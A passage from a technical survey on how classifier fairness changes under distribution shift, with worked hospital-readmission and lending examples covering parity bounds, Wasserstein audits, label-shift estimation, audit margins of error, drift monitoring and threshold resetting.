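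|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady jobs fall from 50% to 20% | 0.36 | 30 points | 30 points | 30% |
| Women over 65 rise from 33% to 50% | 0.125 | 7 points | 15 points | 17% |
| Women over 65 rise from 2% to 30% | 4.0 | 12 points | 62 points | 28% |

The bound is exact in the first row because the lender accepts exactly the people who have become rarer. It is not exact in the second row, because the model's flags are only weakly related to age. In the third, older women become 15 times as common, which makes the variance large because that factor is squared. The last column gives a cruder but sometimes better limit, which is that an acceptance rate cannot change by more points than the percentage of people who have to be replaced. If the source had no women over 65, V would be infinite and only the cruder limit would be usable.

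The bound also does not account for the direction of the change. In the second row, the formula allows the vendor's parity gap to grow from 14 points to 29, but the gap fell to 7 because the extra flags went to the group that had fewer. If the hospital would accept a gap of up to 20 points, a bound of 29 is too high to approve the model, but it does not show that the model will exceed the limit.

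### When base rates move, and when error rates do

For a group-wise prevalence shift, the user needs only the largest change, B, expected in each group's base rate. Each point of change moves the acceptance rate by TPR − FPR points, so for two groups

target gap ≤ source gap + B₁|TPR₁ − FPR₁| + B₂|TPR₂ − FPR₂|.

For the vendor's model, TPR − FPR is 0.7 for both women and men. If the women's readmission rate may move by up to 10 points and the men's by up to 5, the gap can grow from 14 points to 14 + 7 + 3.5 = 24.5. When both rates move by the full amount, the gap reaches 24.5 points if the women's rate falls and the men's rises, but shrinks to 10.5 if both rise. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated population whose base rates respond to the classifier's decisions. The bound was close when the groups' acceptance rates moved in opposite directions and too high when they moved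 together. They also conclude from the formula that the better a classifier separates positives from negatives, the larger TPR − FPR is and the more its demographic parity can suffer.

Equalized odds needs no bound under this shift because the shift does not affect it. It does need one under covariate shift, but there is no comparably simple formula. For equal opportunity, Chen and colleagues find the lowest and highest true positive rates each group could reach, then use the largest gap between groups that those rates allow. In the lending example, suppose the share of people with steady jobs could be anywhere between 30% and 70% in either group. Each group's true positive rate would then lie between 63% and 90%, so two groups that start out equal could end up 27 points apart.

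Chen and colleagues tested how tight the formulas are on real data, using their census income classifiers with separate thresholds for women and men. They moved the classifiers between states and from 2014 to 2018. Neither assumption held exactly. A statistical test suggested that the inputs differed much more than the labels between states, and that the reverse was true over time, so they used the first formula for changes of place and the second for changes of year. Over time, the bound exceeded the actual growth in the parity gap but stayed within the same order of magnitude. Between states, it was useful only for some pairs of thresholds. They plot the comparisons as surfaces but do not state how much the bound typically exceeds the actual growth, so a user cannot tell how much to discount a bound that looks alarming.

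A real shift may also combine the two kinds. Chen and colleagues warn that a user cannot apply one formula after the other without knowing the intermediate population. For demographic parity, the first formula avoids this problem if V covers the whole change in each group's records.

They leave the choice of V or B to future work. A vendor's best evidence is probably past variation. With data from several city hospitals, it can treat each hospital as a target for the others and note the largest shift between any two. The rural hospital may still differ from all the city hospitals by more than they differ from each other.

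### Searching within a Wasserstein distance

The variance V takes no account of how similar two records are. A patient with a blood pressure of 141 is as foreign to a sample containing only 140 and 142 as a patient with a blood pressure of 200. The *Wasserstein distance* avoids this, because it is the least total cost of moving one distribution onto another, and small changes to many records cost little. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, use it to audit a classifier from a sample. They call a classifier ε-Wasserstein distributionally fair if

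the largest |gap| over all distributions Q with W(Q, sample) ≤ δ is at most ε.

The radius δ is the size of shift the auditor wants to allow for. The setting q determines how steeply the weight given to moving a record rises with distance. With q = 2, moving a record twice as far counts four times as much.

Taken literally, this asks for a search through infinitely many distributions. A standard result called strong duality replaces it with a search for one number. Let f be a person's contribution to the gap: 1/p₁ for a positive decision in the first group, −1/p₂ for one in the second, and 0 for a negative decision, where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares of the sample. The average of f is the gap, and its largest value within the radius equals

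the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of [λδ^q + average over the sample of max over x′ of (f(x′) − λ × distance(x, x′)^q)].

Here λ sets the penalty for moving a record. For a given λ, a record moves only if the resulting change in f exceeds the penalty. Since f changes only when the decision does, the only move worth making is the shortest one across the decision boundary.

The audit therefore becomes a packing problem. Each person whose decision could widen the gap has a value (how much the gap would grow) and a weight (the distance to the boundary, raised to the power q). The algorithm sorts people by value per unit of weight and takes them in order until their total weight reaches the limit of N × δ^q, where N is the sample size. It then repeats this with the groups swapped, because the gap could also open in the other direction.

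In an invented sample of ten women and ten men, the model flags three women and five men, a gap of 20 points. Unflagging a woman or flagging another man adds 10 points to the gap. The four people closest to the boundary whose change would widen the gap are at distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so with q = 2, moving them to the boundary uses 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.16 of the budget. A radius of 0.1 gives a budget of 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, which is enough to move the first three people and three-eighths of the probability attached to the fourth. The worst-case gap is therefore about 54 points.

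A modest radius added a lot to the fairness gap there, which the theory may explain. Ehyaei and colleagues show that when people's records lie right up to the boundary, the extra gap grows like δ^(q/(q+1)), where δ is the radius. With q = 2, cutting the radius to an eighth cuts the extra gap only to a quarter. If no records lie near the boundary, the extra gap grows no faster than δ^q, so small shifts do little harm.

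The bound is looser when the groups compared are small. In a simplified version of the audit, where each record moves by at most δ, the extra gap is at most the share of all people within δ of the boundary divided by the share in the smaller of the two sets compared. For equal opportunity, the smaller set is readmitted women, who make up 10% of the vendor's sample. If only 2% of patients lie within δ of the boundary, the bound is 20 percentage points. A real population would have to change in a very particular way to reach it, with borderline women moving one way and borderline men the other.

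### What the Wasserstein certificate leaves out

Ehyaei and colleagues assign an infinite cost to any change of label or sensitive attribute. They justify this as trust in the recorded values, but it also means that every distribution within the radius has the same proportions of readmitted and non-readmitted women and men as the sample, so base rates cannot change. If an infection doubles readmissions among women, the new population is infinitely far from the old one. The lender's population after the factory closure, where the base rate fell from 0.50 to 0.32, is also infinitely far from the original. Even a second sample from the same city hospitals is infinitely far from the first unless its proportions happen to match.

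How much a change in base rates matters depends on the fairness measure. Equalized odds depends only on the records within each combination of group and label. A certificate for it therefore still holds when base rates change, provided the distance those records move, weighted by the original proportions, stays within the allowed limit. But a change in base rates can worsen demographic parity even if the records within each combination stay the same, and the audit does not count that damage.

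Ehyaei and colleagues prove that, with a large enough sample, the worst-case gap computed around the sample is very likely to be at least as large as the actual gap in the population the sample came from. The inequality they state covers only that population, although they describe it as also covering shifted versions. It therefore protects only against a sample that happens to be unrepresentative. A target within δ of the sample is covered by definition, but nobody can check whether a target is that close before seeing it.

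The required sample size is another obstacle. The sample must include more than α²/δ² people, where δ is the radius and α is a constant that depends on the family of classifiers. Ehyaei and colleagues do not give α a value in their tests. If α were 1, a radius of 0.01 would require more than 10,000 people. The formula for α begins with a factor of 48, so the required sample could be much larger.

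Their main experiment used samples of 1,000 people from HELOC, a dataset of applications for credit secured on a home, with age as the sensitive attribute. In each of 10,000 runs, they trained a classifier on a sample and compared the gap in that sample, the worst case at a radius of 0.01, and the gap in the full dataset. The worst case was usually above the gap in the full dataset, but they show this only in plots and don't report how often it fell short. An appendix lists different settings, with a radius of 0.001 and 1,000 runs. More importantly, the experiment contains no shift, because the samples came from the full dataset. It supports the audit as protection against sampling error, which can be large. When they trained one classifier per dataset and measured its fairness on repeated samples of 1,000, the results varied widely on several of eight datasets.

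To use the method for a real shift, an auditor has to choose δ in the units of the inputs, and rescaling an input changes the result. If age is recorded in decades instead of years, the same difference in age counts for a tenth of the distance. Past data can again help the auditor choose δ, if the auditor measures how far records moved between earlier years within each combination of group and label. The algorithm also needs first and second derivatives of the model's score to find the distance to the boundary, so the vendor could run it, but the rural hospital could not because it has access only to predictions.

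### Testing a model against a range of populations before release

A developer who still controls training can refuse to release a model that might become unfair. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* presents the Shifty algorithms, which do this for changes in the mix of subgroups. They train a candidate model on one part of the data and test it on the rest. The test reweights the held-out data to match the new mix and calculates an upper confidence limit on the model's unfairness. The algorithms return the model only if that limit is within the tolerance, and otherwise return "no solution found". If the developer knows only a range for each subgroup's future share, the model has to pass the test for the worst mix within those ranges.

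Suppose the vendor expects women over 65 to make up between 20% and 60% of the women at any hospital that buys the model. A model that flags 52% of these women and 10% of younger women will flag between 18% and 35% of all women. If it flags 38% of men, the parity gap will be between 3 and 20 points, so the model passes only if the fairness limit allows a gap of 20 points plus a margin for sampling error. A wider range covers more populations but makes it harder to find a model that passes. The calculation assumes that nothing changes within an age band, so the model flags the same share of each band at every hospital.

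The developer decides in advance what probability of failure is acceptable, where failure means releasing a model that turns out to be unfair after the shift. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* presents its results only as graphs, which Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, found hard to compare with their own when they reran its experiments on Adult and on a Brazilian dataset. They did confirm that its algorithm, Shifty, reliably kept its fairness guarantee, both when the new demographic mix was known and when it was not. In a second replication, which added a new dataset and another type of classifier, Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), in *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of “Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift”*, found that Shifty never returned an unfair model.

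An algorithm that may decline to answer can more easily achieve a failure rate of zero, so its accuracy and how often it declines matter as much. The original claim was that Shifty loses no accuracy when given enough data. Buchner and colleagues could not verify this, noting that Shifty and its rivals used different classifiers and optimisation methods, which makes them hard to compare. Agafonov and colleagues estimated an accuracy loss of about 3% relative to other fairness methods. They also found too little evidence that more data makes "no solution found" less common, which matters to a developer deciding whether to pay for more data.

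The rural hospital cannot retrain the vendor's model this way, but it could still use the test. It would reweight an audit sample to match each mix it expects and check the upper confidence limit for the worst one. This requires no access to the model beyond its predictions.

### Training for covariate shift

Methods for covariate shift generally require more. In *Robust Fairness Under Covariate Shift*, Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2021) train a classifier against an imagined adversary who chooses the target's unknown labels within limits set by the source data, and require the classifier to be fair under the target's inputs. Singh and colleagues use a causal diagram that marks which variables are likely to shift, and select inputs whose relation to the label should stay the same. Chen and colleagues classify both as methods that assume covariate shift and some unlabelled target data. A vendor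 can use them for a known customer, but not to guarantee fairness for customers it has yet to find.

Neither method requires a limit on the size of the shift, because the unlabelled target records show how far the inputs have moved. Both methods have difficulty when the target contains many people unlike those in the source, because the source then offers little evidence about their labels. A method that reweights source data has to rely on a few heavily weighted people, while an adversarial method gives its adversary more freedom, which makes the classifier more cautious. The unlabelled records also cannot show whether P(Y | X, A) has changed.

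### Fairness as stability across populations

Taturyan and colleagues need less information about the target but give a narrower guarantee. They assume that only the shares of the groups change. The parity gap is then the slope of the overall acceptance rate as the shares vary, so an ordinary fairness constraint on the gap limits how much the rate can change. They also keep the rate close to a chosen level t, such as the acceptance rate of an unconstrained model.

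To do this, they draw the group share π from a range the developer picks and limit the average squared distance between the acceptance rate and t. That average splits into two parts:

gap² × variance of π + (average acceptance rate − t)².

If the total is at most c², neither part can exceed c². The gap is then at most c/s, where s is the standard deviation of π, and at any group share π′ the acceptance rate differs from t by at most

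c × (1 + |π′ − average π|/s).

If group shares are spread evenly between 5% and 95%, s is 0.26. With c = 0.02, the parity gap is then at most 7.7 points, and the acceptance rate is within 5.5 points of t even in a population that is 95% women. The full theorem adds terms for estimation error, which shrink with more data. A wider range of shares increases s and so tightens the limit on the gap, but it also rules out more classifiers.

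A change in group mix doesn't affect the gaps between groups, so this mainly helps a user control the overall rate, and therefore the number of nurses a hospital needs. The version for equal opportunity also allows some changes in base rates, because it keeps the records within each group and label fixed and varies the groups' shares among all people whose true label is positive. Neither version covers a change in the records themselves.

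Taturyan and colleagues train a classifier that is a weighted mixture of simpler ones, each fitted to a different group mix. On Adult, with demographic parity as the criterion, it lost more accuracy than competing methods to reach a small gap, while on COMPAS it did better than two standard methods. They also trained it on California census data and applied it to 11 other states with different racial compositions. In all 11, its acceptance rate stayed closer to t than that of any competing method, but it still varied with the share of White residents because the states differ in more than their racial mix.

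## Measuring fairness and accuracy in the new domain

Once the model is running, the rural hospital can measure the model's fairness on its own patients. It needs a random sample of them, with each patient's score, sex, outcome and the decision made at the threshold the hospital uses. It can then draw up the same table of counts as the vendor and compare the two. If the hospital might fit a correction later, it should keep this sample for testing only.

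### Rates, gaps and margins of error

Each rate comes from a limited number of people, so the gap between two groups is uncertain. If the groups have rates r₁ and r₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ people, a 95% interval for the gap extends

1.96 × √(r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂)

on either side of the measured value. Here n counts only the people the rate describes, which for the true positive rate means those who were readmitted. The table gives the margins for an audit of 500 women and 500 men in which both groups have a base rate of 30% and the rates shown.

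| Measure | People who count, in each group | Rate | 95% margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 500 patients | 0.40 | ±6 points |
| Accuracy | 500 patients | 0.78 | ±5 points |
| True positive rate | 150 readmitted | 0.80 | ±9 points |
| False positive rate | 350 not readmitted | 0.23 | ±6 points |
| Precision | 200 flagged | 0.60 | ±10 points |

The true positive rate has one of the widest margins, and for readmission it is probably the rate that matters most. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) argue in *KAISEN* that a missed patient goes home without support, whereas a false alarm only wastes staff time. To reduce the margin to 2 points, the hospital would need about 3,100 readmitted patients of each sex, which means more than 10,000 patients of each sex in all.

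With 150 readmitted patients per group, a true gap would have to be about 13 points for the audit to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence of fairness. If the measured gap is 3 points, the confidence interval runs from −6 to 12, and a hospital that tolerates at most 5 points can't tell whether the model passes. Roy and colleagues tested an audit procedure on simulated patients, divided into groups in 15 ways. How often a gap reached significance correlated more strongly with its size relative to the smallest detectable gap (rank correlation 0.78) than with its size alone (0.56).

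Sampling error can also create a gap where there is none. Many audits report the absolute difference between two groups' rates, which is never negative. When the true rates are identical, this difference still averages almost 4 points with 150 readmitted patients of each sex. If an audit instead compares four age bands of that size and reports the highest rate minus the lowest, the gap averages nearly 7 points.

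The vendor's figures are uncertain too. Its margin of error on the gap in true positive rates was 7 points and the hospital's is 9, so the margin on the change between them is about 11 points. If the measured gap grows from zero to 10 points, the true gap may not have grown at all.

The formula above is an approximation and is unreliable for small counts and for rates near 0 or 1. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, use Clopper–Pearson intervals for accuracy, which come from exact binomial probabilities, and Newcombe intervals for gaps, which combine a separate interval for each group. If a model catches 6 of 8 cases, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 35% to 97%. *Predicting Clinical Management Decisions from Referral Information in Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* applied models unchanged to a later group of patients, and for one type of decision the data contained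 only eight positive cases among boys. The study rightly treats its subgroup results as descriptive.

Another option is the bootstrap, which recomputes the gap on many random resamples of the data. The analyst should resample patients, not admissions, because one patient's admissions resemble each other.

The analyst should check calibration separately in each group. If the scores of 500 women add up to 120 expected readmissions and 150 women are readmitted, the ratio of observed to expected readmissions is 1.25, with an interval from about 1.08 to 1.42, so the model underestimates women's risk. A ratio of 1 can still hide errors that cancel out, such as scores that are too high for healthy women and too low for sick ones, so the analyst should also compare predictions with outcomes within bands of the score. Roy and colleagues report the worst band as well as the average, because the average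 can hide a large error in one band.

### When labels are late or missing

The hospital can compare the shares flagged without knowing any outcomes. Every other measure in the table needs labels or an assumption that replaces them.

If the hospital assumes covariate shift, it can estimate error rates by reweighting the vendor's labelled cases to match its own patients, provided that the vendor's data include every kind of patient the hospital sees. Reweighting makes the estimate less certain. If V is the variance of the weights w(x) defined earlier, n weighted cases give roughly the same precision as n/(1 + V) unweighted ones. In the earlier example where women over 65 rise from 2% to 30%, V is 4, so 1,000 of the vendor's cases would give only the precision of about 200.

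A hospital without the vendor's data can use the scores themselves. If they are calibrated in each group of the new population, the expected number of true positives is the sum of the scores of the flagged patients, and

estimated true positive rate = sum of scores among the flagged / sum of all scores.

The estimate goes wrong when calibration fails. Suppose the vendor's model gives only two scores, 0.67 to the women it flags and 0.05 to the rest, and a prevalence shift doubles women's readmissions from 200 to 400 in every 1,000. The model now flags 380 women. From the scores, the hospital would estimate 286 readmissions and a true positive rate of 89%. The real rate is still 80%, the same as the men's, so the estimate shows a 9-point gap that doesn't exist. Under a prevalence shift, the hospital should instead carry over the vendor's error rates and estimate the new base rate, which is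 also a step in resetting thresholds.

Late labels cause a different problem when one outcome is known sooner than the other. A lender learns of a default when the payments stop, but it learns that a borrower has repaid only at the end of the loan. If it counts every loan whose outcome it knows, the recent loans it counts will be nearly all defaults. The solution is to include only people whose whole follow-up period has passed. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, left out operations from the last three months of 2023 for this reason. The results then describe a slightly earlier population, and the user has to assume that little has changed since.

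### When only accepted people have labels

A lender can't find out whether the people it rejected would have repaid, even by waiting, so it lacks the labels that would reveal unfair rejections.

In the factory closure example, the lender accepts 160 of the 320 people who would repay in the affected group and 400 of the 500 in the other, so the true positive rates are 50% and 80%. The table compares these rates with what the lender would measure.

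| Labels the lender uses | Affected group | Other group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (impossible in practice) | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Only people the classifier accepts | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Also a random tenth of the others, counted once each | 91% | 98% | 7 points |
| The same people, with each of the others counted ten times | 50% | 80% | 30 points |

In the second row, the classifier accepted every borrower with a known outcome, so the measured rate has to be 100%. Precision doesn't reveal the problem either, because 80% of accepted borrowers in each group repay.

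In the last row, the lender solves the problem by lending to a random tenth of the people the classifier rejects and giving each of them a weight of ten. This is expensive. The classifier rejects 800 people in the affected group, so the lender would make 80 extra loans there and expect 64 defaults. Even then, the estimated true positive rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 11 points. The choice also has to be random. If loan officers pick the 80 most promising applicants and half of them repay, the weighted estimate falls to 29%.

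Missing labels also affect methods meant to improve fairness over time. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) found that, in simulated lending, fairness-aware learning algorithms behaved like a standard algorithm and could not address unfairness in the whole population.

### When group membership is unknown

Many lenders don't record race, and some hospitals have incomplete records of ethnicity. An evaluator who doesn't know which group each person belongs to can learn almost nothing about the groups' rates from the overall share flagged. If half the patients are women and the model flags 31% of all patients, the rate among women could be anywhere from 0 to 62%.

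An analyst can guess each person's group from a name or address, but wrong guesses mix the groups and shrink the measured gap. If 80% of the people labeled as women are women and 80% of those labeled as men are men, the vendor's 14-point parity gap will appear to be 8.4 points. In general, the measured gap is the true gap times a factor equal to the sum of the two shares minus 1, which is 0.6 here. Dividing the measured gap by 0.6 recovers the true gap but also makes the margin of error two-thirds larger.

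The correction assumes that, within each group, the classifier flags the same share of people whose group the analyst guessed correctly as of people whose group the analyst guessed wrong. This is doubtful if the analyst guesses race from an address and the classifier also uses the address. Asking a random sample of people for their group is safer, provided that those who answer resemble those who don't.

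### Whether fairness moved with accuracy

American census data provide large samples and real changes over time. Ding and colleagues trained models on 2014 data from the whole country to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then tested them on data from each year through 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the gap between the shares of White and Black people predicted to earn more than $50,000 stayed almost constant. In the example from Chen and colleagues described earlier, accuracy fell and the parity gap widened over the same years.

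The two results are compatible. Chen and colleagues compared women with men and trained separate models for individual states, and their example shows what can happen within one state. In national figures, opposite changes in different states may cancel out. The labels also changed more than the inputs over time. If base rates rise by similar amounts in both groups, the share accepted in each group can rise too, leaving the gap between them about the same.

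Moving a model to another state had less predictable effects. Ding and colleagues trained a model on data from one state and tested it on the other 49, and accuracy and the parity gap could each rise or fall.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on images from a Boston hospital and tested them on five outside collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that separated sick from healthy patients well in Boston also did so elsewhere, for every combination of diagnosis and sensitive attribute. Fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere much less reliably, as the correlations given earlier show. The researchers chose decision thresholds separately for each dataset. If that includes the outside collections, some of the changes in fairness may come from the new thresholds rather than the new patients.

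The longest follow-up comes from the hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Davis and colleagues trained models on operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then tested the models every three months from 2014 to 2023. The whole dataset covers 1.74 million operations. Nobody used these models to treat patients, so the study shows how a fixed model performs as the population changes, without its predictions influencing care.

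Overall accuracy and calibration worsened in all three models, but the gaps between groups did not follow a single pattern.

- The accuracy gap between Black and White patients widened in the pneumonia model, because accuracy fell further for Black patients. In the readmission model it stayed stable even though overall accuracy fell.
- The accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three models.
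- The calibration gap between women and men narrowed in the pneumonia model. Calibration had worsened for men and stayed the same for women, so the model became fairer by this measure without improving for anyone.

Accuracy can also be higher for the group that the model serves worse. At the start, the readmission model's accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher for women than for men, but the share of readmitted patients it caught was 14 points lower for women. Women had fewer readmissions, and a model can be right about most people in a low-risk group by not flagging them. Ding and colleagues describe a similar case in the Adult dataset, where a standard model is right for 85% of all people and 93% of women, largely because few women in the data earn more than $50,000.

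Even this dataset is too small to answer some questions. The initial test set had about 34,000 operations, yet the interval for the gap between women and men in the share of deaths predicted ran from −23 to +22 percentage points, because few patients died and more than nine in ten were men.

Davis and colleagues also tried recalibrating the models whenever calibration in the whole population deteriorated. This reduced the accuracy gap between women and men in the readmission model almost to its original size. In the pneumonia model, it did not reduce that gap or close the racial accuracy gap. A hospital that repairs a model's overall performance therefore has to measure fairness again afterwards.

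### Whether a correction at the source lasted

Ding and colleagues also tested models that they had corrected for demographic parity. On national data, setting a separate threshold for each race reduced the parity gap from 17.7 points to 0.3 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. A national model corrected on 2014 data still met the criterion in each year to 2018, but a model corrected for one state could lose parity when used in another. Gaps in individual states can also be large even when the national gap is small.

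The intensive-care model from Boston did worse. As described earlier, correcting it in the general units made its equalized-odds gap in the cardiac units three times as large. Schrouff and colleagues also found that the correction reduced the accuracy gap between age groups from 7 points to 0.8 in the general units but raised it from about 7 points to 11.4 in the cardiac units. The uncorrected model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units but more accurate for them in the cardiac units, which may be one reason the correction widened the gap there. The original gaps were about the same size in both places, so comparing their sizes alone would have missed this reversal. An audit should therefore report which group is worse off as well as by how much.

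The X-ray study compared eight rules a buyer could use to choose a model before seeing any data from the new hospital, across 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and sensitive attribute. Models whose internal representation of an image contained the least information about age, sex or race had smaller gaps elsewhere on average. Picking the model with the smallest gap at the source was not the best rule. A hospital that receives only predictions can't measure how much of this information the representation contains, but it could ask the vendor to.

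Correcting a model at the source may still be useful, since many of the X-ray models that were fairer in Boston were also fairer elsewhere. But a hospital buying a model has no good reason to assume that the fairest one in the vendor's tests will also be the fairest in its own wards.

### Models in use

Studies of deployed models are more realistic but usually much smaller. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) recorded every output of an early-warning model in an intensive care unit in Bern for 114 days. They tracked the difference between women and men in AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient who deteriorates above one who doesn't. The gap spiked once, which they attributed to small groups. The log contains 223,840 records but only 64 women, so each 18-day window had about ten new female patients.

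*Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) examined two commercial programs for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Their performance differed significantly from the figures behind their FDA clearance. Results were broadly similar across patient groups, but the study included too few patients from racial and ethnic minorities for a definite conclusion. The labels came from the reports of radiologists who had access to the program's output. If a radiologist missed a clot because the program missed it, the study would count the program's error as a correct negative. Agreement between program and report therefore can't rule out that the program misses clots more often in some groups than in others.

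The evidence on lending is weaker. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) reports racial gaps of 1 to 3 points in approval rates and 1 to 8 points in true positive rates across its test years, with the largest changes in 2020 and 2021. The recession in those years was simulated, so these results give little indication of how a real lender's model would have behaved.

### Monitoring after the first audit

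*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) observes that developers typically audit a model once, at launch, and rarely monitor it afterwards. An alarm on the model's inputs is the easiest kind to set up because it needs no labels. It detects differences between recent and older records, but does not show whether any group is worse off.

Inputs can change without harm if the classifier gives the changed variable no weight. In a pure prevalence shift, the records also change, but equalized odds still holds. Harm can also occur with no change in the inputs to detect. In the earlier heart drug example, the patients' records stayed the same while the true positive rate among men fell by 13 points.

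To detect harm directly, the hospital has to track the gap in true positive rates between women and men, but frequent testing creates false alarms. Suppose 50 women and 50 men are readmitted each month. If the hospital tests the gap every month at the 5% level, it can expect a false alarm about every 20 months and will take about four months on average to notice a lasting gap of 10 percentage points.

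A method called CUSUM instead keeps a running total of the gaps. Each month the hospital adds the measured gap minus an allowance, here 5 points, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. It raises an alarm when the total passes 20. Monthly gaps of 8, 15, 12 and 11 points would give totals of 3, 13, 20 and 26, so the alarm would come in the fourth month. A second total tracks gaps in the other direction. With these settings the hospital would notice a lasting 10-point gap almost as quickly as with monthly tests, but would have a false alarm only about once in five years.

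Alarm settings don't carry over well from one hospital to another. In simulations by Roy and colleagues, false alarms and missed shifts depended far more on which random group of patients they had generated than on which disease the model predicted. Each hospital should therefore set its alarm using its own data from a period when it has good reason to think nothing changed.

Hulcelle, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DriftFair*, try to separate harmful from harmless drift. They sort a model's predictions on the training data into correct ones, false positives and false negatives, then train a decision tree to describe where the errors occur. If the rule for an error-prone region uses a sensitive attribute such as sex, they call the region "unfairness-prone". Drift counts as harmless if the share of people in such regions rises by no more than a small margin δ and the fairness score falls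 by no more than δ. It counts as harmful if either worsens by more than a larger margin η. The method doesn't classify changes between the two margins.

This is more informative than an ordinary drift alarm because it ignores changes where the model works well. The first half of the rule also needs no labels from the target, though the second half does when the fairness score depends on true outcomes. But the model can harm one group in a region even if the rule defining that region doesn't include group membership. If the model fails for patients who live far from the hospital, and most of them belong to one ethnic group, the tree may use distance and leave out ethnicity. Roy and colleagues had a related problem with a diagnostic that searches columns the analyst chooses for the source of a gap. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly, but when they gave it the wrong columns, it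 recovered none of 48 cases and gave no warning.

The tests of DriftFair don't settle whether its alarms are right. Hulcelle and colleagues trained a model on Californian census data to predict whether a household owns its home, then applied it to other states. Some rules covered hundreds of households, but most comparisons produced only a few rules covering about ten each, and the unfair region in the Florida comparison contained three households. In a second test, on COMPAS data, they created the drift themselves by splitting the data unevenly by race.

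After an alarm, DriftFair generates artificial examples and retrains the model. In these tests, retraining left the equal opportunity score almost unchanged, at 0.99 on the census data and about 0.75 on COMPAS. The rural hospital could still use the detection step on its own labelled patients to decide where to look. Before acting on an alarm, it should count the people in the region and compare the error rates, with margins of error, for women and men there.

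## Changing decision thresholds for the new domain

The rural hospital can't change the vendor's model, but it chooses the decision threshold and can set different ones for women and men. Hardt and colleagues call the result a "derived predictor", because each decision depends only on the score, the group and sometimes a random draw. A preprocessor is more complicated, so it is only worth using if it works better than changing the thresholds.

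Asiaee and Aryan propose an algorithm called TAP-GPPS that resets thresholds to restore demographic parity after a group-wise prevalence shift. It uses labelled source data, along with target records that show each person's group but not the outcome. Suppose 10% of women at the rural hospital are readmitted, compared with 20% in the city, while the men's rate is still 40%. The model then flags 17% of women and 38% of men. The hospital can see these two shares but doesn't yet know the base rates.

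### Estimating each group's new base rate

Since this kind of shift leaves the true and false positive rates unchanged, the hospital can rearrange the earlier formula for the acceptance rate:

new base rate = (share flagged − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

For women this gives (0.17 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 10%. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) developed the general version for any number of classes in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. The method works even if the scores are biased or badly calibrated, but it fails if the classifier can't separate the classes, since TPR − FPR is then zero. A small difference between the two rates also magnifies sampling error. With 500 women in the hospital's sample and the vendor's rates measured on 1,000, the estimate of 10% has a margin of error of 5 to 6 percentage points.

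The other common method, expectation maximisation (EM), uses the scores themselves. It takes the old base rate as its first estimate. It then corrects every score for the current estimate, takes the average corrected score as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. If the model gives only the two scores used earlier, 0.67 for flagged women and 0.05 for the rest, the estimate goes from 20% to 15.7%, then 13.5%, and eventually reaches 10%.

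EM needs calibrated scores, which Asiaee and Aryan get by temperature scaling, a method that makes all of a model's scores more or less extreme by a single factor. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that on image data, temperature scaling left the average prediction systematically different from the true class shares, and that adding a correction for each class reduced the error. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) presents a method that updates the base rate one case at a time and did better than EM-type methods, also on images. In Asiaee and Aryan's tests, EM and the method of Lipton and colleagues gave almost the same results.

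### Correcting the scores

A score s that was accurate in the city is now too high for women. If p is a group's old base rate and q its new one, Bayes' rule gives

corrected score = w₁s/(w₀ + (w₁ − w₀)s), where w₁ = q/p and w₀ = (1 − q)/(1 − p).

For women, w₁ is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5 and w₀ is 0.90/0.80 = 1.125. A woman with a score of 0.30 therefore has a corrected score of 0.15/0.9375 = 0.16.

Correcting the scores does not make the decisions fairer. If the hospital wants to visit everyone with at least a 30% risk, it now has to raise the women's threshold on the vendor's score from 0.30 to 0.49. That would match visits to risk, but it would also flag fewer women, widen the parity gap, and lower the women's true positive rate, which the shift had left equal to the men's.

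### Choosing thresholds that equalise acceptance

For parity, TAP-GPPS picks a common acceptance level and finds the threshold that produces it in each group. It repeats this for a range of levels and keeps the one with the lowest estimated error, provided the remaining gap is within a set tolerance.

The table shows what happens if the hospital flags a quarter of each group. The error rates at the new thresholds are invented.

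| | Women, old threshold | Men, old threshold | Women, new threshold | Men, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 17% | 38% | 25% | 25% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 88% | 58% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 18% | 3% |
| Precision | 47% | 84% | 35% | 93% |
| Share of decisions that are wrong | 11% | 14% | 17% | 19% |

The parity gap is gone, but the true positive rates now differ by 30 points. With 1,000 patients of each sex, the nurses reach 8 more women who would have been readmitted and 88 fewer such men, and make 50 fewer visits in all. A hospital that cares mostly about missed patients would probably be better off leaving the thresholds alone.

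The score correction matters less here than the description of the algorithm suggests, because it never changes the order of scores within a group. The 250 highest-scoring women in 1,000 are the same with or without it, and so are the decisions at any given acceptance level. The new base rates matter only for choosing that level.

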